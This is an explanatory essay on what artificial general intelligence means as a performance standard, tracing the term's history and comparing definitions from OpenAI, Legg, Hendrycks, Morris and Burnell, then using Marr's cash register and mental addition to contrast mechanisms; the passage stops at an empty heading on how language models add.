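# Artificial general intelligence as a goal about tasks: how it differs from narrow AI and from brain emulation

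## Where the term comes from and what it was set against

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that matches human performance across the range of cognitive tasks, however it works inside. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which can do only one task or family of tasks, such as playing chess or translating text. AGI also differs from brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's structure and activity closely enough to behave as that brain would. Researchers disagree about how to make the definition of AGI precise. According to IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' professional association, they have no agreed test for whether a system qualifies.

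In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

The definition distinguishes performance, which is how well a task gets done, from mechanism, which is the internal steps and parts by which a system produces its result. A task is a piece of work with some standard for doing it well, and a cognitive task is one whose difficulty lies in perceiving, learning, remembering, reasoning or deciding, rather than in bodily strength or dexterity. If two translators produce equally good versions of a letter, one by working through it with a grammar and a dictionary and the other because she grew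 up speaking both languages, their mechanisms differ, but the definition counts only their performance. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), then at Google DeepMind, likewise assess what a system can accomplish and stay "agnostic" about how.

### The founders' aim and the turn to single tasks

The ambition to build artificial general intelligence is about half a century older than the term. In August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and two other American researchers proposed that ten men spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College studying what they called artificial intelligence. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) started from the conjecture that people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The researchers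 wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought one summer might bring a significant advance on at least one of these.

To "simulate" intelligence could mean getting the same results as a person or going through the same steps, and the proposal allows both. Its topics include how to program a computer to use a language and how to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts. McCarthy and colleagues had little reason to choose between the two meanings in 1955, and they did not do so.

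The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the phrase was marketing from the beginning, used to make a set of unrelated problems appeal to a funder. The proposal does cover a strange mixture of topics, from the theory of how long a calculation takes to the role of randomness in creative thought. But people can pursue one goal by many unrelated methods, and others in the field kept stating the goal. *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024) collects examples. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon titled a 1961 report on their General Problem Solver "GPS, A program that simulates human thought". Nils Nilsson, writing in 2006, wanted machines that could do every job humans are paid to do. All three men thought they were describing AI, although Newell and Simon's title refers to how people think and Nilsson's aim concerns the work people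 do.

By the 1970s, according to the magazine American Heritage, nobody could get a computer to understand a simple children's story as well as a four-year-old does. Most research turned to narrower goals. Some researchers worked only on vision, some on robots that could move about, and some on "expert systems", programs that apply a store of specialist information to one field such as medical diagnosis. Pei Wang's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction that he still updates, places this turn in the 1970s and 1980s and attributes it partly to the difficulty of the original problem. The industrial results were mixed. The best-known success came in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue, a computer that only played chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to the Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines*, Deep Blue reviewed possible moves and picked the one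 that a rating system scored highest.

### How the name arose

The earliest reported use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud at the University of Maryland. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and fully automated armies could set off an arms race that no government would be able to stop. He used the term for the AI systems that would run these factories and armies. Such systems would equal or outdo the human brain "in complexity and speed", could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could serve in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence.

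Gubrud used two standards in that sentence. The first, complexity and speed, describes the machine itself, and a computer could equal the brain in both while doing nothing useful. The second is the work the machine can do, and his examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analyzing intelligence data and planning a battle. What mattered, he wrote, was that such systems could replace human brains in those tasks. They might be modeled on the brain but did not have to be, and they did not need to be conscious. He probably compared them with the brain mainly to estimate dates, since he went on to extrapolate the growth of computer power to the point, a few decades away, where computers would overtake brains at the same price.

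Gubrud had factories and armies in mind, but later readers have tended to omit this context. Burnell and colleagues, for example, quote his definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound like a statement about human activity in general.

The people who spread the term had not read him. Around the turn of the century, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel writes that he "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the alternatives less. He dates Legg's email to "2002 or so", whereas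 Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, give 2001. Goertzel dates the book itself to 2005 and Wang dates it to 2006, but the usual citation is 2007.

Goertzel had doubts about every word of "artificial general intelligence". "General" bothered him because no real system will ever be totally general; each will be better at some kinds of problem than others. But he liked that the word echoed the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

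Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, set the new field apart from "run-of-the-mill" AI research by its explicit focus on "engineering general intelligence in the short term". They were not neutral observers, since they were the chief architects of the Novamente AI Engine, one of the projects in the volume. Their account of AGI, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, differs from Gubrud's because it does not refer to human performance. It requires a system to have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", solve varied problems in varied contexts, and learn to solve problems that it did not know about when its makers built it. Today's common definition, one of several in competition, is based on what people can do, so it is closer to Gubrud's obscure 1997 paper than to the book that made the term popular.

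The AGI movement started small, with a 2006 workshop that drew about 40 researchers. A conference series followed in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Wang writes that many of these researchers saw AGI as just the original AI, with a letter added to distinguish it from the problem-specific work that had come to be called AI.

### Three different projects

Building a program for one task, building a machine that can do what people can do, and copying a brain are three separate goals. Deep Blue is an example of the first. Its engineers succeeded when it won at chess, and it didn't need to be able to read a newspaper.

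In its charter, OpenAI uses "AGI" to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than parity with humans because it requires better performance, but looser because it leaves out whatever nobody pays for. Success is still measured by work done. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, cite the charter as evidence that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion when a company announces that it has met its own definition, but a weaker objection to the idea of matching human performance, which outsiders can define and test for themselves.

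A small example of brain emulation is OpenWorm, an open-source project to simulate the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose nervous system has 302 neurons. The simulation succeeds if it does what that particular nervous system would do, including making the same mistakes, just as a perfect emulation of a poor chess player would play chess poorly.

The three can overlap in a single machine. A working emulation of a capable adult's brain would presumably count as AGI too, since the definition doesn't depend on the mechanism. As research programs, though, they have different goals. Wang distinguishes projects that try to reproduce the brain's structure from projects that aim at problem-solving capability, and says the best way to reach one such goal is usually a poor way to reach another. Someone copying a brain has to worry about biological details that may be irrelevant to solving problems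 and that someone seeking only capability can ignore. Wang also separates capability from behaving exactly like a human, which is the goal in Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, where a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Multiplying ten-digit numbers instantly would give a machine away in Turing's game but wouldn't count against it as AGI.

### Strong AI and superintelligence

In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas complains to Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or when they are really asking whether the machine is conscious, though both ideas have their own names.

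"Strong AI", as the philosopher John Searle used the term, is a claim about having a mind. Goertzel loosely paraphrases it as the hypothesis that a system that behaves as if it has a mind should be credited with one. AGI, by contrast, is a level of performance that a machine could reach whether or not it had a mind.

Superintelligence requires a higher level of performance than AGI. In an early version of *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". A system that equaled ordinary people at every cognitive task but never beat the experts could be AGI without being a superintelligence.

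American officials now use "superintelligence" differently. In September 2026, President Donald Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred name for all AI, Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. In federal documents, the phrase may therefore refer to quite modest software.

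### Neural networks, training and benchmarks

Most of the systems people now argue about are neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and one more adjustable number, *b*, and passes the total through a simple function, *f*. With inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the unit's output is *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*).

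Training sets those numbers. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with a target, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Engineers choose the arrangement of units and the training procedure, but nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. Deep Blue's programmers could point to the rating system that scored its moves, but researchers have to work out a trained network's mechanism afterwards, and often they manage it only in part. This is one practical attraction of a definition that doesn't depend on mechanism.

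Neural networks are an example of what is usually called brain-inspired AI, which takes an idea from neuroscience without trying to reproduce a brain. Dietrich and colleagues write that when AI researchers widely took up neural networks in the 1980s, they drew on simplified models of neurons descended from a 1943 proposal by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts and ignored the neuroscience of their own day. Dietrich and colleagues also find no convincing evidence that living neurons learn by the error-correcting method most common in AI, although they cite work suggesting that a more brain-like process might approximate it.

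A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. They usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Agüera y Arcas argues to Musser that people can ask such a model to do an open-ended range of things, even though predicting words sounds like a single task, because predicting text well requires learning both grammar and a good deal about the world. If he is right, how narrowly developers trained a system is a poor guide to whether it is narrow AI.

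Checking such a claim requires a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, a system explores unfamiliar environments without verbal instructions and has to discover the goal for itself. The AGI Society records that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% through the standard connecting software and 99.9% on the same tasks through an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. A benchmark score therefore measures the whole system, including the software around the model. It can also mislead if the test questions or their answers have leaked into the training text, because a high score may then reflect little more than memory. For this reason, Burnell and colleagues want test items kept private. They also want a broad sample of adults to attempt the same items under the same conditions.

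## What it means to match human performance on cognitive tasks

To test whether a machine meets the definition of AGI, a tester has to decide which people to compare it with, how close counts as a match, and which tasks to set. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, compares nine well-known accounts of AGI. The one closest to plain human parity is by Shane Legg, a coauthor of the paper, who defines AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. According to the paper, this definition leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?".

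These gaps matter in practice. In Google DeepMind's 2025 podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, Legg says that when he talks to people who expect AGI in three years, or in twenty, he often finds that they mean something different by the term, and that he sometimes agrees with them about what will happen.

### Which humans?

The median adult has never learned to read a chest X-ray, so a program that beats the median adult at this task may still be useless in a hospital. The same program may fail if the tester compares it with radiologists instead.

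Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. Their "Competent AGI" reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, "Expert AGI" the 90th and "Exceptional AGI" the 99th. This is sensible for one task at a time, but the comparison group changes from task to task, and nobody has ever belonged to all the groups. Although the label "Competent" suggests an ordinary adult, a Competent AGI could be a middling radiologist, tax lawyer and translator of Polish all at once.

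Burnell and colleagues prefer one fixed comparison group, a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school diploma or equivalent. They would rank a system against this sample on ten broad abilities, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system at the median on all ten would be better rounded than most people. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on every one (½ to the tenth power). People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, so the real share is higher. But even if every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, under the usual bell-curve assumptions, the share would be only about one in eleven.

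A third choice is the "well-educated adult" used in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The machine should know roughly what one such person knows, for instance that an object moving at constant velocity has no net force on it, but it doesn't need a specialist's knowledge of radiology. The paper explicitly rejects a "superhuman aggregate" of everything that well-educated people collectively know.

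Other definitions compare AI with people in the professions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists "high-level machine intelligence", a term from surveys of experts, for AI that could do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". Presumably this means a typical member of each profession, since a typical human can't practice most professions. The same list includes a much harder standard, AI that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

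The largest possible comparison group is humanity working together. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use this group as a standard for superintelligence rather than AGI. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on one problem with 2010 technology. They limit the technology because people perform better with better tools, and without some limit, the experts could build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem.

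The human standard for AGI depends on which tools people are allowed to use. A median adult with a smartphone can translate a menu or find a cube root, which a median adult in 1980 could not have done. Burnell and colleagues would give people and machines access to the same external tools. Morris and colleagues think the right choice may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they might compare it with a person using modern driver-assistance technology, since that is the realistic alternative.

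Legg uses typical people as the standard because a lower one would admit machines that fail at things we expect of almost anyone, while a much higher one would exclude many people we credit with general intelligence. He calls a system that meets this standard "minimal AGI" and reserves "full AGI" for one that covers the whole spectrum of human cognition, including inventing new physical theories and writing great symphonies.

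Some theorists entirely reject human performance as a standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined meaning because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools, and that human abilities suit a narrow set of tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar argument and suggests that people may regard their own intelligence as general because it flatters them.

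Legg once tried to measure intelligence without using humans as the standard. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an earlier interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he describes a would-be universal measure that scored a system across an enormous range of possible tasks and gave simpler tasks more weight. But a task's simplicity depends partly on which "reference machine", or idealized computer, you use to describe it, and the theory doesn't specify one. He came to think that human intelligence in a human-like environment was the natural choice. This seems a fair answer to the theorists. A comparison with people is somewhat arbitrary, but it is still usable if the tester specifies which people.

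### What counts as a match?

Comparing a machine with a person by average score can be badly misleading. Suppose an auditor marks an office's monthly payroll out of 100. The clerk who prepares it scores 90 every month because she always leaves a few small mistakes that take minutes to fix. A program also averages 90, but it scores 100 in nine months out of ten and 0 in the other, when it pays every employee someone else's salary.

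The program matches the clerk's average score of 90 but is less reliable. She never has a bad month, whereas the program, if its bad months come at random, has about a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of getting through a year without one.

If the program always failed in December, the clerk could prepare that month's payroll herself. But if it failed at random, someone would have to check every payroll, which might take as long as preparing it. A program with the same average score would be far more useful if it flagged the months with uncertain results. Morris and colleagues therefore treat asking for help when needed as one of the abilities a general system needs.

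Burnell and colleagues warn that a generative AI system can produce "wildly different results" when given the same task several times, especially if the task has many steps. They discuss this variation as noise that makes scores uncertain, but to an employer it is a defect in the product. Averaging over more runs makes the average more precise but doesn't improve the bad runs. A better comparison would also include how often the system and the people succeed on every attempt, and how serious their worst failures are. People make mistakes when they get tired or careless, so a system could match their reliability without being perfect.

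The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long included reliability in his definition of AGI. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that reliability was part of the original idea of AGI, citing an experiment that Loru and colleagues published in 2025. People and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give confident answers anyway. A test that counted only matching verdicts would not have shown this difference. The experiment covered one task and older models, so it is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

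How to score speed is a separate choice. Hendrycks and colleagues make it one of their ten abilities, worth a tenth of the total score. Burnell and colleagues want to measure it alongside their ten abilities rather than as one of them, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. A system that did everything correctly but took hours over each answer would therefore lose some marks on the first scheme and none on the ability profile of the second, though it would be too slow for tasks such as driving.

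None of these definitions sets a limit on cost. Morris and colleagues argue that a system should count as AGI based on what it could do, even if nobody uses it, because law or ethics may prevent its use. High cost can also prevent it. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed AI job fell fourfold each year, a job costing $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years. By these definitions, a machine could be AGI for years before it was cheaper than hiring someone. The definitions can still mark a scientific milestone, but anyone using them to predict unemployment also has to consider what the machine costs.

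### Do driving, cooking and nursing count?

Most jobs mix cognitive and physical work. Driving is mostly cognitive, since turning a wheel takes little strength and the hard part is seeing what is on the road and anticipating what it will do. Cooking includes cognitive work, such as planning dinner from what is in the fridge, and physical work, such as boning a fish, which mostly takes dexterity. A nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse and then have to lift him.

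Early ideas of AGI included physical tasks. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare, tell jokes, grease a car and get into a fight. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes a later proposal by Ben Goertzel that a robot should enroll at a human university, take classes as people do and get a degree.

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an Internet connection. If she is right, people narrowed the definition partly to leave out what machines were bad at.

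A better reason for leaving out physical abilities is that a paralyzed mathematician can still do mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". Morris and colleagues think physical skill makes a system more general but isn't necessary for AGI, though they allow that a machine might need a body to learn some of what it has to know. Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, include motor movements among the outputs they would test.

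The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, proposes two jobs as a broader test than Turing's imitation game. The first is a robot that looks after an old man in his own home for ten or twenty years. It has to cook, tidy up and help him in the bathroom, but much of what Brooks describes requires understanding people. The robot must tell a regular visitor from a stranger who shouldn't come in. As the man starts to forget nouns, it must work out what he means by "the red thing over there". When his daughter arrives, it might whisper to her that he is cranky today and explain why. If it finds his pajamas wet and he asks it not to tell his children or his doctor, it has to decide whether to respect his privacy.

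In the other job, which needs no body, a hospital asks a planning system to design a dialysis ward. Brooks stipulates that nobody has designed one before, so that the system can't copy thousands of examples. It must settle the layout, equipment and staffing, and think of things that nobody has mentioned, such as how bored relatives will get in the waiting room or what happens to patients when bad traffic makes several of them late. Then it has to defend the plan when managers try to cut costs and when an insurer asks about risks.

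To separate the cognitive part of such jobs from the rest, you could imagine giving the machine a strong, skillful helper who follows instructions but makes no decisions. The ward planner would hardly need one. The care robot could have the helper cook and tidy, but would still have to decide what Rodney should eat and which things on the floor are trash. This separation doesn't work for lifting him out of bed, which Brooks points out takes split-second decisions about how to move a frail and unsteady body. There would be no time to instruct the helper. Some nursing therefore counts as cognitive work even though a machine without a body couldn't do it.

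Brooks offers no score for either job. He thinks we would only find out whether the machines were good at these jobs by challenging the machines continually over many years, which makes his test more realistic than a benchmark but much less convenient. His bar for the ward planner may also be too high. A reader of the essay replied that people often design new things badly at first and improve them later, so a system that got the first dialysis ward right would be a superintelligence. That seems correct if the comparison is with one typical adult, but Brooks compares the job to assignments given to senior military officers, who are hardly typical.

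### The main wordings compared

Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, AGI has to do most of the work that has economic value better than humans do, and with a high degree of autonomy. Read literally, this includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI intended this, because the company shut its robotics division in 2021. They also observe that the definition may miss emotional intelligence and artistic ability except where these contribute to economically valuable work, such as selling books or running a company.

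The charter doesn't define "humans" either. Morris and colleagues think its definition best fits their 99th-percentile level. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) restates the definition as work "at or above human level", which lowers the requirement from outperforming people to equaling them. OpenAI may now care less about the exact wording. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time", and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles he published in 2026 put less emphasis on AGI than the charter did.

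Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, suggested an even more commercial test, in which an AI is given $100,000 and must make $1 million within several months. Legg objects that a trading algorithm might pass but be unable to do anything else, and that many people would fail.

Legg's wording has shifted slightly. His minimal AGI "can at least do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus quotes a social media post in which Legg asks for "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks", and accuses him of moving the goalposts. The post is stricter because the machine has to beat typical people, but also looser because "virtually all" permits a few failures.

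Those few failures could decide whether a system counts as AGI. On the podcast, Legg says that a system that fails any task in his test suite doesn't meet his definition. If it passes them all, a team gets a month or two to look for something that people can typically do and the system can't, and one such task is enough to disqualify it. This is a very demanding rule. Suppose the suite has 1,000 tasks and 99% of people can do each one. If their failures were independent, only about one person in 23,000 would pass everything. Failures tend to cluster in the same people, so the true share would be higher, but it could still be small. The standard that Morris and colleagues propose is closer to what "typical" ought to mean. They would require a very high percentage of tasks, probably short of 100%, because individual people aren't consistently good at everything either.

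| Wording | Comparison group | What the system must do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans", with no further detail | Outperform them at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Abilities with no clear economic value |
| Legg's minimal AGI, on the Google DeepMind podcast | Typical people | Every cognitive task they can typically do, as far as a determined team can tell | Exceptional feats |
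| Hendrycks and colleagues | One well-educated adult | Match or exceed that adult across ten equally weighted abilities | Specialist know-how, motor skills, touch |
| "Competent AGI", from Morris and colleagues | Adults who have the skill in question | Reach their median on most non-physical tasks and be able to learn new ones | Physical tasks, autonomy, actual use |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with a secondary education | Receive a percentile on each of ten abilities, with no single pass mark for AGI | Speed and behavioral tendencies, which need separate tests |

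Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean the Competent AGI level, so that level is the closest thing Google DeepMind has to a company definition. However, the company's researchers don't all compare AI with the same group of people.

### Three hard cases

A system that does any desk job well but sits idle until a person starts each task would probably fail OpenAI's definition for lack of autonomy. Morris and colleagues could accept it, because they rate autonomy on a separate scale and expect people to give some very capable systems little independence. Legg's wording is harder to apply. People typically notice for themselves that something needs doing, and if noticing is a cognitive task, the idle system can't do it. The size of the task matters too, because prompting a system for every email is very different from telling it once to run the office for a year.

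A system that works normally all day but loses the day's memories overnight could finish any task that fits into a day. It would fail Legg's test, though, because it couldn't learn a job over several months, which he thinks any new employee has to do. It would also fail under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, in which long-term memory storage is worth a tenth of the score and only 100% counts as AGI. For Morris and colleagues, the answer depends on whether learning a skill and losing it by morning counts as learning.

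In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, commenter David Duffy compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, and says that such deficits don't show a lack of general intelligence. This is plausible for patients, but the definition requires matching human performance, and a patient who can't form new memories doesn't match typical people at remembering things.

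Engineers could have the forgetful system write a diary and read it every morning. If this worked as well as ordinary memory, the diary should count under a definition based on performance. Hendrycks and colleagues might not count it, since they distrust tasks that a system could solve by "compensatory strategies" and want to test for people's underlying abilities. In this respect, their approach is less about what a system achieves and more about how it does so.

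The last case is a system that does all desk work involving text and speech but cannot see. Vision is one of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test, so the system can't score 100%. Legg would fail it too, because one of his examples of a human ability that AI lacked in 2025 was judging which of two cars is bigger when one is farther away. The system might pass if AGI only has to manage most cognitive tasks, as both Morris and colleagues and Genewein and colleagues say.

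A blind lawyer obviously has general intelligence, but the rules that exclude the machine would also exclude her. If her other abilities make up for her lack of sight, the machine's other abilities should count in the same way. In this case, the choice between "most" tasks and "all" tasks matters more than the choice between a typical adult and a well-educated one.

### Does AGI need goals of its own?

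Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that a system without autonomous, goal-directed behavior isn't AGI, however well it scores. Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous who says he is no expert, similarly suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals when its situation changes, and adapt as it pursues them. If this is right, a system that only answers questions lacks something essential, even if it learns to answer more of them correctly.

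Conner was responding to the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who argued in a 2026 commentary in *Nature* that existing AI systems already have general intelligence. They concede that these systems don't form independent goals as people do and typically act only when a user sets them a task. But they compare the systems to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering accurately whenever asked and otherwise doing nothing. They say such an oracle would be intelligent, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but isn't part of intelligence.

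Conner thinks this avoids his question, which is whether the oracle would have *general* intelligence, and he has a point. The oracle seems intelligent because it answers every question correctly, but answering questions is only part of what people do with their minds.

The historical sources that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite only partly support them. Goertzel and Pennachin asked for "autonomous self-control" in 2007. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Marcus Hutter, who that same year defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. In that framework, as Genewein and colleagues explain it, the environment includes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. The agent has to work out how to score well, often through long sequences of actions, but it doesn't choose what earns the score, so it pursues goals that someone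 else set.

If AGI is defined by tasks, looking at what those tasks require can settle much of the dispute over agency. Brooks's ward planner gets its goal from the hospital, but it still has to notice that late patients need a backup plan and adopt making one as its own goal. A care robot that waited for an instruction before helping a man who had fallen would be bad at its job. A system that can't form such goals will fail these tasks, so agency need not be a separate condition. If the system can form them but needs someone to switch it on each morning, a timer could do that. The remaining objection is that AGI must want something for itself, apart from any job people give it, but neither of Brooks's jobs requires that.

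## The comparison with calculators: one task, several mechanisms

A definition based on performance works only if people can judge how well a machine does a task without knowing how it does it. Defenders of such definitions often point to the pocket calculator. It doesn't work the way a brain does, yet nobody denies that it adds. Adding therefore can't require working like a brain, and you can tell whether a machine can add just by checking its answers. They argue that if this is true of addition, it should also be true of translating a letter or planning a dialysis ward.

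Whether a calculator does what a brain does depends on what counts as doing the same thing. Calculators come closer to it than some newer machines do.

### Marr's cash register

In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which people need to understand any machine that processes information. The most abstract is what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The next is the algorithm, which covers how the machine represents its inputs and outputs and the steps that lead from one to the other. The last is the hardware that carries out the algorithm. The term "mechanism" in the definition of AGI includes both the algorithm and the hardware.

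Marr's example was a supermarket cash register, which computes addition. It adds prices rather than multiplying them because shoppers expect that buying nothing will cost nothing, that the order of the goods won't matter, that paying for them in two piles will come to the same total, and that returning an item will cancel its price. These rules are not quite enough to define addition, though Marr thought they were, because when written as algebra they also fit the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 4 = 1. But he was right that you can specify what the register should do without mentioning digits or transistors.

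The comparison with a brain is awkward at the level of procedure, because a person and a machine may add in the same way. Marr writes that cash registers usually work with decimal digits, add the rightmost ones first and carry when a column comes to more than nine. A child who methodically adds two numbers from right to left may be following the same algorithm. The designers of pocket calculators could have converted every number to binary and back, but according to Marr they mostly kept to decimal throughout. His example therefore shows for certain only that the child and the register differ in hardware.

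In the simplest case, machines that perform the same task differ only in their hardware. Marr mentions a computer that two programmers built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to play tic-tac-toe by the standard method that never loses. It would be silly to say that this machine can't really play because it is made of wood. Programmers can also rewrite any parallel program as a series of steps. Marr uses this fact to answer people who think computers can't do what brains do because a brain works on many things in parallel and a computer takes them one at a time.

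The definition of AGI, however, ignores procedure as well as hardware. A fair test of the definition requires machines that get the same answers by clearly different procedures. Several machines meet this requirement when they add 36 and 59.

### How people add 36 and 59

To add 36 and 59, most people learn at school to add the units (6 + 9 = 15), write down the 5, carry the 1, and add the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9), which gives 95. You could also add 60 to 36 to get 96, then subtract 1 because 59 is one less than 60.

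In *Non-adaptive strategy selection in adults with high mathematical anxiety* (Ashkenazi and Najjar, 2018), 48 students in Jerusalem added pairs of two-digit numbers in their heads and explained after each sum how they had done it. About half the students were unusually anxious about mathematics. Overall, the students reported working column by column in 56% of trials. Both groups used this method 74% of the time when the sum needed no carry. When it did need one, the figure fell to 50% among the calmer students and 27% among the anxious ones. Rounding the second number up, as in solving 36 + 59 as 36 + 60 − 1, rose from 1% to 12% when a carry was needed. The anxious students pictured the sum written out vertically in a fifth of these harder trials.

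Response times support the general picture, which helps because people can be wrong about what goes on in their own heads. In *No developmental fronto-parietal shift in brain activation during mental arithmetic* (Artemenko and Avcil, 2026), children, younger adults and older adults took about 1.8 seconds longer, on average, when a problem required carrying in addition or borrowing in subtraction. These problems also raised activity in frontal and parietal brain areas. The size of the answer can't explain the delay, since 38 + 57 and 35 + 60 both make 95, but only the first needs a carry. Among sums that do need one, *Categorical and continuous*, a brain-imaging paper on carrying, reports that 24 + 37 is easier than 17 + 39, because 4 + 7 is less than 7 + 9. This would make sense if people add the units separately.

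Most adults probably just remember that 6 + 9 = 15. *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* recounts early evidence that first graders adding two single digits take about 410 milliseconds longer for each extra unit in the smaller number, as if they were counting up. Adults take only about 20 milliseconds longer per unit, which seemed too fast for counting. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, argue that adults may still count, very quickly and unconsciously, but their claim covers only numbers up to 4. Other adults solve a sum like 6 + 9 by taking 1 from the 6 to turn the 9 into 10, then adding the remaining 5. Neth and Payne (2025), in *Decade effects in mental addition*, describe this as a common fallback, especially for larger digits.

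Brains add in several ways, and one person may switch between them from one sum to the next, so "what a brain does" can't refer to a single procedure. This variation supports the argument better than the calculator does. A student who carries and a student who rounds and then adjusts are both adding, and a teacher who marks only the answers gives both full credit.

### How a calculator adds them

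General-purpose computers use binary, in which the places are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on instead of 1, 10 and 100. In binary, 36 is 100100 (32 + 4) and 59 is 111011 (32 + 16 + 8 + 2 + 1). Adding them gives:

100100 + 111011 = 1011111

The result is 64 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1, or 95. A simple adding circuit works from right to left, as a child does, but it carries only once, in the leftmost column, where two 32s make 64. It doesn't need the carry from 6 + 9 that slows people down.

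A pocket calculator of the kind Marr had in mind stores each decimal digit separately as four binary digits. The 6 becomes 0110 and the 9 becomes 1001, and their sum is 1111, or 15. That is too large for one decimal digit, so the circuit adds another 6 to skip the six four-digit binary values that decimal digits don't use. The result is 1 0101, a carry of 1 and a digit of 5. Adding the tens digits and the carry gives 0011 + 0101 + 1 = 1001, or 9. Apart from adding the extra 6, the circuit follows the method taught in school.

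### How language models add them

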